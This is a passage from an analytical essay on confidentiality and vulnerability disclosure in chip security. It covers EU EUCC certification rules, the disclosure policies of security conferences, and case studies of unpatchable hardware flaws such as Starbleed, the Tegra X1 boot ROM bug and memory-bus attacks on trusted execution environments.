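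*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* amended the rules four months before BSI issued this certificate. ENISA now has to publish the security target for each certificate on its website, and the certification report must outline the approach, configuration and depth of the testing. The certification body may mention shortcomings that the laboratory discovered, but doesn't have to. The Commission also dropped the requirement to explain in detail how the product meets each assurance requirement. BSI cites the amendment in its Infineon report. If half a sentence on the attacks is enough to satisfy the new rule on depth, the amendment has changed little for a buyer who wants to know how hard the laboratory tried to break the chip.

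### Where the duty of silence comes from

An evaluation laboratory's contract with the vendor is the most direct restriction on what it may say. The contract normally includes a non-disclosure agreement that covers both the vendor's documents and the laboratory's own findings, and the vendor can sue the laboratory if it leaks either. These contracts are rarely public, so outsiders can't compare their terms.

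Even without an NDA, a laboratory would have to keep client information confidential to stay accredited. ENISA's *Accreditation of ITSEFs for the EUCC* (2025) bases accreditation on ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard for testing laboratories (ITSEF is the EUCC's term for an evaluation laboratory). The standard requires a laboratory to make a legally enforceable commitment to protect all information it obtains or creates while working for a client. Because this includes information the laboratory creates, a flaw it discovers is as confidential as the vendor's circuit diagrams. The laboratory must also tell the client in advance what it intends to make public. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TS 23532-1:2024* (2024), a supplement for Common Criteria laboratories, likewise includes confidentiality among its aims.

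The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/881* (2019), known as the Cybersecurity Act, also requires laboratories and certification bodies to observe professional secrecy about everything they learn in their assessments. The duty extends to their staff, committees and subcontractors. It does not apply to disclosures that EU or national law requires, or to disclosures to the competent authorities of the countries where they work.

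Article 43 of the EUCC rules requires laboratories, certification bodies, national authorities, ENISA, the Commission and "all other parties" to protect business secrets and other confidential information. The article doesn't define confidential information or specify when the duty ends, and it makes no exception for a flaw that puts the public at risk.

To test products at the "high" assurance level, a laboratory also needs authorization from the national authority. The authority interviews the staff, reviews a pilot evaluation and checks for further measures to protect sensitive information. It must withdraw the authorization if the laboratory stops meeting the conditions. For a firm that depends on this work, losing the authorization could be a more serious threat than a lawsuit.

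However, insiders can still share knowledge under the duty of silence. Suppose a laboratory develops an attack while testing one vendor's chip and realizes that it would also break a competitor's chip it tested earlier. It can't warn the competitor without revealing a client's secrets, but the law allows it to tell the authorities, who can then ask certification bodies to check other certified products. Laboratories, chip makers and certification bodies also share methods through the confidential attack catalogue. University researchers and small companies choosing a chip have no access to any of this information.

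### Chips that never get a certificate

When a chip fails its evaluation, the public usually learns nothing. The European Commission's list of what ENISA must publish includes certificates, their status and the accompanying reports, but nothing about rejected or abandoned applications. The EUCC's rules on handling vulnerabilities apply only to products that have received a certificate, so they don't cover a chip that a laboratory breaks during its first evaluation.

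The best outcome is for the vendor to redesign the chip and have it tested again. The vendor can also rewrite the security target to exclude the weak function, aim for a lower assurance level, or give up on certification and sell the chip without advertising it as certified. Some national certification bodies have listed products under evaluation, so an attentive reader might notice that one had disappeared but wouldn't learn why.

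This silence also makes it hard to compare laboratories. No public figures exist, but suppose for illustration that one chip in five arrives with an exploitable flaw, and that vendors repair every flaw the laboratory finds. If one laboratory finds 90% of the flaws, 2% of the chips it passes can still be broken. If another finds half of them, 10% of the chips it passes can be. Both produce certificates with the same wording. If they had to publish how often they found a flaw, the first would report 18% of chips and the second 10%. If both had evaluated enough similar chips, buyers could start to ask why the rates differed.

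Regulators check the laboratories. National authorities must review at least 4% of certificates each year. Certification bodies that issue certificates at the "high" level undergo a peer assessment at least every five years, and for smartcard chips the assessors also examine the laboratory. ENISA publishes the results once sensitive information has been removed. The peer assessment is a safeguard against a careless laboratory, because the assessors look at actual evaluations. But it relies on a small community of insiders checking each other, and a buyer can't use it to learn how well a particular chip resisted attack.

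### When a certified chip turns out to have a flaw

Articles 33 to 39 of the EUCC rules govern flaws discovered after certification. The December 2025 amendment left them unchanged. ENISA's *EUCC Guidelines on Vulnerability Management and Disclosure and ECCG opinion* (2025) advises on how to apply them.

The vendor must record every potential flaw it learns of and analyze its impact within a time "appropriate" to how serious and exploitable the flaw is. For a chip, the analysis can include scoring the attack the way the laboratory did. *EUCC cyber certification scheme enters early adopter phase* (2025), a summary by YesWeHack, which sells bug bounty services, reports that the guidelines also call for the vendor to establish whether the flaw is new. The vendor should keep the analysis for at least five years and notify the certification body if attackers may already be using the flaw.

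The vendor must send a full report to the certification body or the national authority if the flaw probably affects the chip's conformity with its certificate. The vendor makes this assessment, which gives it a good deal of influence over the outcome. At the strongest level, an attack that scores 30 points breaks the certificate, while one that scores 31 is a residual vulnerability that the vendor only has to monitor. Rating the attacker as an "expert" rather than "proficient" can easily change the score by more than one point. The certification body can ask for the vendor's information and disagree with its score, but only if it knows that there may be a flaw.

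The report covers the impact, the risk of an attack and whether a remedy exists. Where relevant, it also explains how someone could exploit the flaw, and the vendor must restrict who sees that part. According to YesWeHack, ENISA's guidelines allow the vendor to do this using either the Traffic Light Protocol, a system of colored labels for how far recipients may share a document, or the security rules for certified development sites.

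The information gets less detailed as it passes from one body to the next. The certification body tells the national authority about the flaw's impact, the planned changes to the product and any implications for other certified products. It must leave out how to exploit the flaw, although the authority can use its investigative powers to ask for more. The authority then informs ENISA and its counterparts in other EU countries. Omitting the method keeps attack instructions away from people who don't need them, but an authority trying to work out whether another chip has the same flaw may need help from the certification body that knows the details.

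Makers of products that depend on a chip should hear about potential flaws earlier. If a potential flaw in a chip affects a composite product, the chip vendor must inform that product's certificate holder. The European Commission sets no deadline for this warning, and the EUCC gives no right to the warning to a company that built an uncertified product on the same chip. ENISA planned to add guidance on composite evaluations in a later update to its guidelines, which would be useful because most smartcard chips end up in composite products.

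If the flaw is not residual and can be remedied, the vendor proposes a remedy and the certification body reviews the certificate, again with no fixed deadline. The rules give vendors at most 30 days to propose a remedy for other kinds of non-conformity, but expressly exempt vulnerabilities from that limit. If a non-residual flaw can't be remedied, the certification body must withdraw the certificate.

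The duty to publish comes last and is narrow. Under Article 39, when a certificate is withdrawn, the vendor must disclose and register any "publicly known and remediated vulnerability" in the European vulnerability database or another online repository. The article therefore doesn't oblige the vendor to publish a flaw that nobody could fix, even if the certification body withdrew the certificate for that reason. It also doesn't cover a flaw that the vendor has fixed but only insiders know about.

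It makes sense not to force a vendor to announce an unfixed flaw in millions of cards while they are in use, but the lack of any duty to disclose it after they expire is much harder to justify. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't create that duty, because its reporting requirement covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

The public can see a certificate's status change from "in force" to "withdrawn" on ENISA's website, but the rules don't require anyone to publish the reason. A certification body also withdraws a certificate when it issues a replacement that lasts longer, and a vendor can request a withdrawal at any time. "Withdrawn" can therefore mean that the certificate was routinely renewed, that the vendor no longer sells the product, or that someone has broken the chip.

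Buyers learn more from a suspension than from a withdrawal. A certification body can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days, or up to a year if the national authority agrees. The vendor must then tell its purchasers and the public why, leaving out only sensitive information and anything that would create a security risk. But the certification body can withdraw a certificate without suspending it first, so buyers may learn more about a problem the vendor can fix than about one it can't.

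### What laboratory staff publish

People who work at these laboratories do publish, but mostly about methods. In 2011 Jasper van Woudenberg, Marc Witteman and Federico Menarini of the Dutch testing firm Riscure described how to time laser pulses by recognizing patterns in a chip's power use, and showed that the technique worked on protected smartcards. Other laboratories and chip designers could learn from the paper, but a bank couldn't use it to decide which card to buy.

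In a 2017 paper, Eleonora Cagli, Cécile Dumas and Emmanuel Prouff trained neural networks to recover secrets from power measurements that a chip's countermeasures had deliberately misaligned. Cagli and Dumas worked at CEA-Leti, a French research institute that also runs an evaluation laboratory. The three tested the method on simple chips, simulated data, and secure hardware in what they called only "a modern chip".

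Another solution is to attack a product whose design is not confidential. In 2019 the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI asked the country's evaluation laboratories to test WooKey, an encrypted USB drive with public hardware and software designs. The agency and the laboratories then wrote a joint paper about the exercise, which gave outsiders a rare chance to see how different laboratories approach the same product. But WooKey was built from an ordinary microcontroller, so the exercise shows less about how they would approach a high-security smartcard chip.

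Some firms also attack products on their own initiative. In 2024, Thomas Roche of NinjaLab published an attack on an Infineon cryptographic library, after practicing on a card he could program himself. He worked from products on the market, not from a client's files, so no evaluation contract prevented him from publishing.

A firm that evaluates chips for clients and also publishes its own research has to be able to prove where a result came from. The safest way is to buy the chip in a shop, give it to engineers who have never seen the vendor's confidential documents, and keep dated records of how they found the flaw. The firm can also avoid chips it is evaluating or has evaluated. If a result grew out of client work, the firm will probably need the client's permission to publish it, and a vendor is more likely to give permission for a chip it no longer sells or for a paper that doesn't name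 the product.

Confidentiality rules don't work perfectly, because engineers can't forget what they have read. Someone who has studied one generation of a chip has a good idea where to look in the next. A small laboratory that has tested chips from all the large vendors may have no one left who could attack one of them without inside knowledge. The laboratories' published work is therefore probably a good guide to which attack methods exist, but not to which current chips the laboratories can break.

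### Is the secrecy justified?

The best argument for secrecy is that it gets vendors to share their design files with laboratories. An evaluation lasts a few months, and a laboratory that had to work out the design for itself could spend most of that time on it. The EUCC is voluntary, so some vendors would leave it if they expected the technical report to become public. Others would hand over as little as they could. Laboratories would then find fewer flaws before chips went on sale.

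A technical report could also serve as a manual for attackers. It has to describe each successful attack in enough detail for the certification body to follow it. If the flaw is in the silicon, those details would stay useful to attackers until the last cards expired.

Under ENISA's guide, an attack gets more points if the attacker needs confidential design information. Publishing the design would remove those points, and some attacks could then fall below the threshold even though the chip had not changed. This is one reason the sites where companies design and handle chips matter to the certificate. For the Infineon chip, TÜV's audits covered sites in Bangalore, Wuxi and Manila, among others.

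But relying on a secret design is also a weakness in the scheme. Cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A certificate that depends partly on a secret design becomes less reliable each time someone with access to the design changes jobs or loses a laptop, and buyers cannot tell how much of the score depends on that secrecy.

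The secrecy also keeps buyers from knowing whether two chips with the same certificate passed by very different margins and after very different amounts of work. A large bank can demand more information under an NDA, but a small maker of door locks probably can't.

Secrecy also makes mistakes more likely to persist. Anyone can see that BSI's Infineon report gives the certificate's expiry date in one place as "xx Month 20xx", a harmless template leftover because the correct date appears elsewhere. But only a handful of people could notice a wrong assumption in the technical report, and it could carry over into the next evaluation because laboratories reuse earlier results. The flaw that Roche found went unnoticed for 14 years and about 80 evaluations. Secrecy about evaluations may not be the main reason, because the library's code was also confidential and the attack required an unusual specialist.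 Still, outsiders might have spotted the gap sooner if they could have seen which operations the laboratories had measured.

Most of the benefits of secrecy come from protecting designs and attack instructions. A certification body could therefore publish the number of days a laboratory spent on a chip, the number of samples it used and the classes of attack it tried without giving an attacker much help. The amended rules on testing depth already give it a reason to do so. Publishing the score of the best attack would be riskier, because criminals could use it to choose which certified chip to attack first.

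## What academic venues require before they publish

University researchers need to publish, so a conference or journal can pressure them to tell the vendor about an attack by refusing their paper until they do. Often nobody else checks whether they have. University ethics boards mainly protect people who take part in studies. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, note that such boards may decline to review vulnerability disclosures or lack the expertise to judge them.

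The specialist venue for attacks on chips is the conference on Cryptographic Hardware and Embedded Systems (CHES), which began in 1999 and belongs to the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR). Authors publish their CHES papers in a journal, the IACR Transactions on Cryptographic Hardware and Embedded Systems (TCHES), and present them at the conference. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P) and the USENIX Security Symposium cover all of computer security, including hardware.

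### The written rules

CHES requires the least of authors. Its calls for papers for 2025 and 2026 have no clause on disclosure, though the 2026 call has detailed rules on anonymity, page limits and conflicts of interest. The only rule is one sentence in the *Publication Ethics* of its journal, TCHES: "When applicable, we expect authors to follow a responsible disclosure process." Responsible disclosure is an older name for CVD. The journal doesn't define "when applicable", set a period for the vendor or specify a penalty. It is stricter about data, and may reject papers whose authors don't share their code or measurements. New editors take over each year, so the rules for CHES 2027 may differ.

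The vague wording is partly excusable, because many CHES papers propose new designs or test methods on the researchers' own boards, so the researchers have no vendor to tell. But it also leaves authors who have broken a product on sale to decide for themselves what they owe its maker.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P) has the strictest rule of the three. For the 2027 symposium, authors who have found a vulnerability must disclose it by the rebuttal deadline, the last day for answering reviewers' questions. The organizers strongly recommend disclosing before submission, and authors who haven't must explain why and describe their plan for disclosure. The chairs extend the deadline only in exceptional situations. S&P doesn't accept papers conditionally, so reviewers may reject a paper if its authors haven't yet told the vendor. A research ethics committee also examines papers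 that reviewers flag.

The S&P rule for 2025 recommended telling the vendor 45 to 90 days before publication and did not require authors to do so before submission (quoted in Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024, *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*). The 2027 rule sets a latest date for telling the vendor, but no minimum period before publication. S&P publishes accepted papers as soon as it has the final version, which is due within a month of acceptance. A vendor that hears of a flaw on the last permitted day could therefore get less than 90 days before publication.

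USENIX has become less strict about prompt disclosure. In its 2025 guidelines, which Cranor and colleagues also quote, USENIX expected researchers to disclose flaws as soon as they discovered them. Reviewers could reject a paper if the authors had waited without a convincing ethical reason. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), which covers the 2027 symposium, has no such rule. The ethics appendix is now optional, though the organizers strongly encourage it and suggest the 2026 guidelines as a source of examples. Reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds, but the call doesn't specify whether those include late disclosure.

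| | CHES 2026 and TCHES | S&P 2027 | USENIX Security '27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the vendor | Expected "when applicable" | Required by the rebuttal deadline | No specific rule |
| Penalty for not doing so | None stated | Possible rejection | Possible rejection on general ethical grounds |
| Delay for an embargo | No stated procedure | Chairs may allow more time in exceptional cases | On request, until August 11, 2027 |
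| Withholding code or data | May lead to rejection | Sharing strongly encouraged | Authors must explain why |

Even at conferences with detailed rules, authors report their ethical decisions unevenly. Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers from four leading security conferences in 2024, including S&P and USENIX Security but not CHES. Responsible disclosure was among the most common ethics topics, but authors seldom weighed harms against benefits in their papers. Readers may therefore learn that the authors told the vendor, but not much about how they decided what to publish.

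### The CHES calendar and the 90-day embargo

TCHES has four submission deadlines a year. Authors who submitted on January 15, 2026 could expect a decision on March 15. The final version was due on April 14, 89 days after submission. According to its *FAQ*, papers appear about a month after that, or roughly 119 days after submission.

If the authors tell the vendor on the day they submit, a 90-day embargo ends one day after the final version is due and about a month before the paper appears, so no dates have to change. A 45-day embargo would end on March 1, two weeks before the authors learn whether the journal has accepted the paper. If they wait for that decision before telling the vendor, the vendor gets only about 60 days before publication, and if they wait until they submit the final version, about 30. TCHES sets no date for telling the vendor, so its written rules don't clearly exclude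 either delay.

Suppose the authors report a flaw on January 15 and the vendor asks for 180 days. If the authors have not yet submitted the paper, they can wait for the April deadline, and the paper would appear in mid-August, about 211 days after the report. They have fewer options after submitting. TCHES allows withdrawals before the decision only in exceptional cases, such as severe technical flaws, and authors then need the editors' consent to resubmit. They could ask the editors to hold an accepted paper, but TCHES has no published procedure for this. A request for major revisions delays a paper by at least three months, but reviewers are supposed to make that request because the paper needs work.

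Authors can't withdraw a paper from S&P once they have received its reviews. If they wait until the rebuttal deadline to tell the vendor about the vulnerability and then learn that a fix will take six months, they probably have to ask the chairs for an exception. This is a practical reason to tell the vendor before submitting.

USENIX has the clearest arrangement for delaying publication. It normally publishes papers from the first of its two submission rounds after receiving the final versions on January 14, 2027, but on request it will hold a paper until the symposium opens on August 11. A vendor that learned of the flaw on the submission date, August 25, 2026, would then have 351 days before publication. Papers from the second round all appear on August 11, 197 days after submission. The fixed date also helps authors refuse a vendor that keeps asking for more time.

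All three venues let authors post a preprint during review, so the journal's schedule matters mainly to authors who choose to wait for publication.

Ender, Hahn and colleagues (2024) reported the vulnerability described in *JustSTART* to the vendor 230 days before the last submission deadline for the TCHES issue that carried the paper. They had found a way to load an altered design onto Xilinx chips despite a digital signature check. The chips were field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits a customer can reconfigure after buying them. The researchers contacted Xilinx, which AMD owns, on February 27, 2023, and it replied the next day. The submission deadline was October 15.

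AMD published its *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* on February 13, 2024, after 351 days. The researchers posted their paper, *JustSTART*, two days later, and TCHES published it on March 12. Its disclosure statement thanks Xilinx for its "excellent responsible disclosure process", and AMD thanked the researchers by name. But no update can remove this flaw, so the company didn't need the year to develop a patch for chips already sold. *JustSTART* mentions that Xilinx would update its documentation. Customers can block the attack by permanently setting the chip to accept only encrypted designs, and many could have done so sooner if they had known.

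Vendors don't always want a long embargo. *Chypothermia* (2026) describes a side-channel attack that relies on stopping a chip's clock. The researchers told AMD and Microchip about it on June 15, 2026, after finishing a first version of the paper, and planned a 45-day embargo. Both companies replied within three days, and neither asked for more time.

### What authors leave out

Besides choosing when to publish, authors decide whether to name the chip, release their code and measurements, or test a model still on sale. A paper that identifies the chip only as "a commercial smartcard" can still teach other researchers a new method. The authors may leave out the name because the vendor lent them samples on that condition, or because they fear a lawsuit or a court order.

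The chip's name is useful because related products often contain the same chip or software. *sec-certs* (2023), a study of certification records, recounts how researchers attacked Google's Titan security key. The NXP chip inside it was hard to attack directly, so they searched public certification reports for smartcards with a similar chip and practiced on a card that gave them more control. The same records can help defenders, and *sec-certs* used them to identify more certified products affected by known flaws. A bank could search them for products affected by a new flaw, but only if it knew which chip to look for.

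Naming a chip also helps attackers, who can use the name to trace related products. However, an attacker can buy several cards and try a published method on each, while few buyers can afford to test every card they consider. Leaving out the name therefore probably hurts buyers more than it slows a well-equipped attacker. Withholding it for a short time may be worthwhile if the vendor is replacing the chip, but there is less reason to do so once the replacement is on sale.

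Suchanek, Jancar and colleagues reported in *ECTester* (TCHES, 2025) that they had worked out the countermeasures on 13 smartcards from five major manufacturers, all but one of those they tested. These countermeasures mix random numbers into calculations with a secret key, so that measurements from different runs are harder to compare. The researchers could recover the random values without measuring power use if the card let them choose certain mathematical settings. Their abstract doesn't name the manufacturers. It isn't obvious that "when applicable" covers this work, because understanding a countermeasure is only a step toward extracting a key, though a vendor would probably still want to know about the findings.

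Authors can also attack an older model. This limits the harm to current customers, but lets the vendor reply that its newer products are different, which readers can't check until someone attacks one. *Breaking ECDSA with Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks* (2025) names both of its targets, a Fairphone 4 and a Raspberry Pi 4, which already had successors on sale. In October 2025, about two months before the paper came out, its authors notified Fairphone, the Raspberry Pi Foundation, the chip makers Qualcomm and Broadcom, and the developers of the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL and libgcrypt. According to the disclosure statement, none of them raised concerns about publication. This is less surprising for the library developers, because neither library promises to resist attackers who can take physical measurements.

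The venues say more about code and data than about names. Ender and colleagues released the tool they had used to find their flaw, and the IACR published a reviewed copy in May 2024. Other researchers and attackers can both use it to look for further flaws. Sharing measurements lets readers without a laboratory check the analysis, and is probably safer if the measurements come from a test chip with a made-up key.

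In 2026, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy let authors delay releasing exploits under embargo, but its reviewers wouldn't evaluate proprietary material that would never become public. USENIX required authors that year to justify anything they withheld, and reviewers who disagreed could insist on its release or reject the paper. Acceptable reasons could include that the material was covered by an NDA or exploited an unfixed flaw. For 2027, authors who can't submit code or data because of an NDA must say so in an appendix on open science.

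This rule is useful because reviewers learn when a contract limits what they can check, but it covers only code, data and similar material. None of the three venues specifically asks authors whether a vendor persuaded them to leave a chip's name or a result out of the text. USENIX comes closest by asking authors in general terms to disclose facts that might help readers interpret the work.

Some researchers reject such conditions altogether. In *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2*, Tattikota and Immler (2026) named the chip they had analyzed and shared their work openly. They complained that people who enter bug bounties and public challenges do the work at their own risk and may then face "unacceptable terms" before the organizers officially accept it.

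### Reviewers who work for chip makers

About 100 people serve on the CHES 2026 program committee, which reviews papers for TCHES. Eight of them work for the chip makers NXP, Intel, Infineon and STMicroelectronics. Others come from Google, NinjaLab and two organizations with evaluation laboratories, CEA-Leti and TÜV Informationstechnik. TCHES aims to balance industry and academia on the committee, and recommends at most three members from any one institution, which is the number NXP and Intel each have.

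Reviewers who design or evaluate smartcards know things that most academics don't. A designer can tell whether an attack would work against the countermeasures in real products, or whether the paper makes it look easier than it is. An evaluator may recognize an idea that laboratories have used for years. But an evaluator who knows it from a client's chip can't cite the evidence, so the authors may receive a criticism they can't check.

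A reviewer who works for a chip maker may read about an attack on the company's own product before the authors have told the company. For a paper submitted in January, this could happen almost four months before publication. A reviewer from a rival company could also learn of a weakness that affects both companies' chips, giving the rival time to fix it quietly.

The main protection is confidentiality. The IACR guidelines (2011) forbid reviewers to discuss a submission with anyone outside the review. An Infineon engineer who reviews an attack on an Infineon chip therefore must not warn colleagues, even if they are about to start production of another chip with the same flaw. Most reviewers probably follow this rule, since they depend on their reputation in a small field. But an outsider would find it very hard to detect a breach, because a company can always say that its own engineers found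 the flaw.

Conflict-of-interest rules could prevent the problem, but they mostly cover relationships between people. Under the IACR (2022) policy, reviewers have an automatic conflict if they supervised an author's thesis, shared a workplace with an author in the past two years, or published at least two works with an author in the past three. Close relatives of an author and reviewers who are writing a very similar paper also have one. Working for the company whose chip the authors attacked does not create an automatic conflict. Even two people at the same company don't have one if they work at distant sites.

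The IACR does require reviewers to tell the editors about anything else that might bias them, including business relationships, and the editors can exclude those reviewers. A conscientious Infineon employee would presumably disclose this for a paper on an Infineon chip. S&P goes a little further and requires committee members to declare competing financial and other interests in the work itself. USENIX's list of conflicts includes consulting work and ties to an organization that funds an author's research, but it prohibits "adversarial" conflicts, so authors probably can't exclude a vendor's employees just because they expect hostility.

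TCHES could automatically treat employment by the target's maker as a conflict of interest without losing much expertise. Each paper needs at least three reviewers, and the editors would still have 90 people to choose from even if they excluded everyone from the four chip makers. They could ask the vendor's employees for technical advice once the authors had told the vendor about the vulnerability. If the authors described the target only as "a commercial smartcard", the editors wouldn't know whom to exclude, so the authors would have to give them the chip's name in confidence.

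### Proposals for common policies

The 2024 report by Cranor and colleagues came from a working group of the Computing Research Association, a North American body. The group wanted computer science conferences to adopt clear policies on responsible research, and offered advice that each could adapt. It proposed that authors reporting a vulnerability describe what they had done to tell the vendor or a coordinator, or give their plan and timeline for doing so. Authors who thought disclosure would do more harm than good should explain why and say how else they had reduced the risk.

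CHES could adopt this by adding one question to its submission form. An author who had attacked only a homemade test board would answer in a sentence, and reviewers would no longer have to guess whether "when applicable" applied. The answers would also be easier to compare than the disclosure statements now scattered across acknowledgments and appendices.

The proposals are harder to apply to flaws in silicon. Cranor and colleagues advise giving vendors enough time to fix a flaw before publication, and say that in certain cases authors should withhold some results until someone has mitigated the problem. If the only remedy is to replace the chip, a vendor could use this advice to argue for delaying publication for years. A conference that adopts it for hardware would need to set a latest publication date, as USENIX does for the papers it holds.

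Cranor and colleagues also suggest that conferences recruit a separate ethics committee and publish the number of papers it reviews and the broad results. Such figures would show whether S&P ever rejects a paper because the authors hadn't told the vendor. They have no firm answer for preprints, which they call a "work in progress". If conferences became much stricter, some authors might post their attacks online first.

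## Flaws that cannot be patched

Embargo rules are mostly written for flaws that somebody is working to fix. An unpatchable flaw is one that no software or firmware update can remove from chips already sold, so the vendor can correct only the chips it has yet to make. The finder and the vendor still have to choose a publication date, but they can't wait for a patch.

### Permanent faults, and faults that only look permanent

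A vendor can update anything that a chip loads from rewritable memory, but not the chip's circuits or the code that the factory wrote into read-only memory.

| Fault | Example | Why no update removes it | What can still help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot code in read-only memory | Nvidia Tegra X1 (2018) | Nobody can rewrite the code after the chip leaves the factory | Corrected code in new chips |
| Hard-wired cryptographic engine | Xilinx 7-series (2020) | The faulty steps are circuits | A newer chip, changes to the circuit board |
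| Physical leakage | Power measurements on Xilinx chips (2011) | Circuits draw power as they handle the key | Changing keys often, better countermeasures in new chips |
| Poorly protected memory bus | Intel and AMD servers (2025) | The encryption engine is a circuit, and the attacker can reach the wires | Guarding the machine |
| Weak memory cells | Nvidia A6000 (2025) | Rapid access to some cells disturbs their neighbors | Error correction |

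A fixable flaw is easy to mistake for a permanent one. In 2019 a researcher found that Tegra's bootloader, a later stage of its startup software, let an attacker defeat the check on what the device runs. Nvidia could fix this because the bootloader sits in rewritable memory, though the flaw sounded as serious as the boot code flaw of the year before. 3DTested's *Nvidia Quietly Patches Tegra 'Selfblow' Exploit* reports that Nvidia fixed it after missing the date it had promised.

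BadRAM, a 2024 attack on AMD servers, tampered with the memory modules using about $10 of equipment, but AMD blocked it with firmware that checks the memory at startup. The fix held for less than a year. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), a summary of a talk, describes how the same line of research got past the check by interfering with the memory only after startup.

A patch cannot always undo the damage a vulnerability has caused. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. Each processor derives keys from this secret and uses them to prove what firmware it is running. AMD may be able to fix the vulnerability in the firmware, but an attacker who already has the secret can probably continue to forge the proof, because an update doesn't change the chip's secret.

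A software flaw can also be permanent in practice. Thomas Roche found a flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library, but some of the security keys that used the library accept no firmware updates, so their owners could get a fix only by buying new ones.

### The remedies that are left

The vendor can revise the chip, as Raspberry Pi did with its RP2350 after a public hacking challenge, but this protects only future buyers. Existing owners can replace the chip, which is feasible for a bank card but much harder for a part soldered into a hospital scanner. Sometimes they can limit the damage by changing a setting, such as the one that makes Xilinx's newer chips accept only encrypted designs. They can also change how they use the chip, such as by keeping it in a locked room or no longer using it to store a key that many devices share.

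The vendor's cheapest response is to declare the attack out of scope, meaning that the vendor never claimed the product would resist it. A certification body may withdraw a chip's certificate, but this doesn't make cards already in use safer.

### Starbleed

An FPGA, or reconfigurable chip, typically loads its circuit design from a separate memory chip each time it starts. Companies encrypt the design so that competitors can't copy it and saboteurs can't alter it. *The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2020) showed how an attacker could make Xilinx's 7-series chips decrypt their own designs. The decryption engine acted on parts of a design before checking it for changes, so an attacker could use a doctored file to read out the contents 32 bits at a time. Reading out a design for one mid-sized Kintex-7 chip took 3 hours and 42 minutes, and one for the largest Kintex-7 would take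 about 10 hours. The attacker could then encrypt an altered design that the chip would accept as genuine.

Earlier attacks on the same chips had required careful power measurements or expensive optical equipment. This attack needed only access to the connection through which the chip receives its design. In some products a networked microcontroller controls that connection, so a remote attack was possible in principle.

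The researchers told Xilinx about the flaw on September 24, 2019. The next day, Xilinx confirmed that the flaw existed and that it couldn't be fixed without changing the silicon. Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2020) announced the flaw, by then named Starbleed, on April 16, 2020, 205 days after the researchers reported it. Xilinx planned to publish its advice to customers at the same time as the paper. It maintained that the only proven form of the attack required close physical access, and told customers to design products that make such access difficult. Moradi told All About Circuits that the team had worked closely with Xilinx during the disclosure.

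The flaw affects every 7-series chip and, in a milder form, the older Virtex-6. According to Ender and his coauthors, the 7-series brought in about 35% of Xilinx's revenue, and Xilinx had half of the FPGA market. FPGAs can stay in use for decades, some of them in aircraft, medical devices and industrial plants. Electronic Design's *Starbleed FPGA Hacks Aren't as Bad as You Think* (2020) criticized the general press for hyping the danger. That criticism may be fair for a product in a locked cabinet, but it is less fair for one that a competitor can buy and take apart.

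Ender and colleagues suggested two partial defenses for existing chips. A company can obfuscate its design, which makes a decrypted copy harder to understand but takes up extra space on the chip. It can also rewire the circuit board so that an attack is likely to cut the power and erase the key. The rewiring works only if the key is in battery-backed memory, and it requires new or modified boards.

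The lasting remedy was to buy a newer chip. The three researchers couldn't reproduce the attack on Xilinx's UltraScale series, which checks designs differently. But four years later, Ender and other colleagues reported the unpatchable UltraScale flaw in *JustSTART*.

### The Tegra X1 boot flaw

When a Tegra chip starts, it runs a small program called the boot ROM, which is meant to ensure that the device loads only approved software. Kate Temkin, a member of a group that wrote unofficial software for the Nintendo Switch, found that this program mishandled certain USB requests. Anyone holding the device could use the mistake to run their own code before the restrictions took effect.

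Temkin reported the flaw to Nvidia and Nintendo, refused any reward and planned to publish on June 15, 2018. SecurityWeek (2018) quoted her as saying she was reporting it "as a courtesy to help aid remediation efforts" and reduce the effect on users. She also had an interest in the flaw becoming usable, because the Switch firmware she was developing depended on it.

The embargo ended almost eight weeks early. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reported on April 23 that Temkin had released working code, apparently because somebody else had leaked the flaw. A second group, fail0verflow, claimed to have found it first and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Reported Nvidia Tegra X1-Based Vulnerability Affects Every Nintendo Switch Made To Date*, had planned its own announcement for two days later.

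Every Switch made until then had the flaw, and Nintendo had sold nearly 18 million of them. Nvidia's Shield, Google's Pixel C tablet and other devices had it too. Security Affairs (2018) reports that it affects Tegra chips older than the X2, while the official US entry, NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, lists "some" Tegra processors released before 2016. Nvidia emphasized in its public notice that nobody could exploit the flaw over the internet.

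Nvidia can make small corrections to a chip's boot ROM in the factory, but not afterwards. Within a few months, people who tested new consoles found that Nintendo had begun to sell corrected ones. Owners of older consoles could do nothing about the flaw, but many didn't want to, because it let them run any software they liked. The flaw mainly hurt Nintendo and the game publishers, whose restrictions no longer worked on those consoles.

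### Three attacks on the memory bus

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area in a processor, meant to let a customer run a program on someone else's server without the server's operator seeing the data. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls such technology critical to cloud computing. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia's Confidential Computing extends the protection to GPUs. The processor signs a statement, called an attestation, of what it is running and whether the protection is on. The customer checks the attestation before sending any secrets.

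In autumn 2025, two teams published three attacks on these systems. In each, the attacker inserts a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Published | Memory and targets | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 30, 2025 | DDR4: SGX and SEV-SNP | About $50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | September 30, 2025 | DDR4: SGX | Under $1,000 | Extraction of an attestation key |
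| TEE.fail | October 28, 2025 | DDR5: SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Extraction of attestation and other keys |

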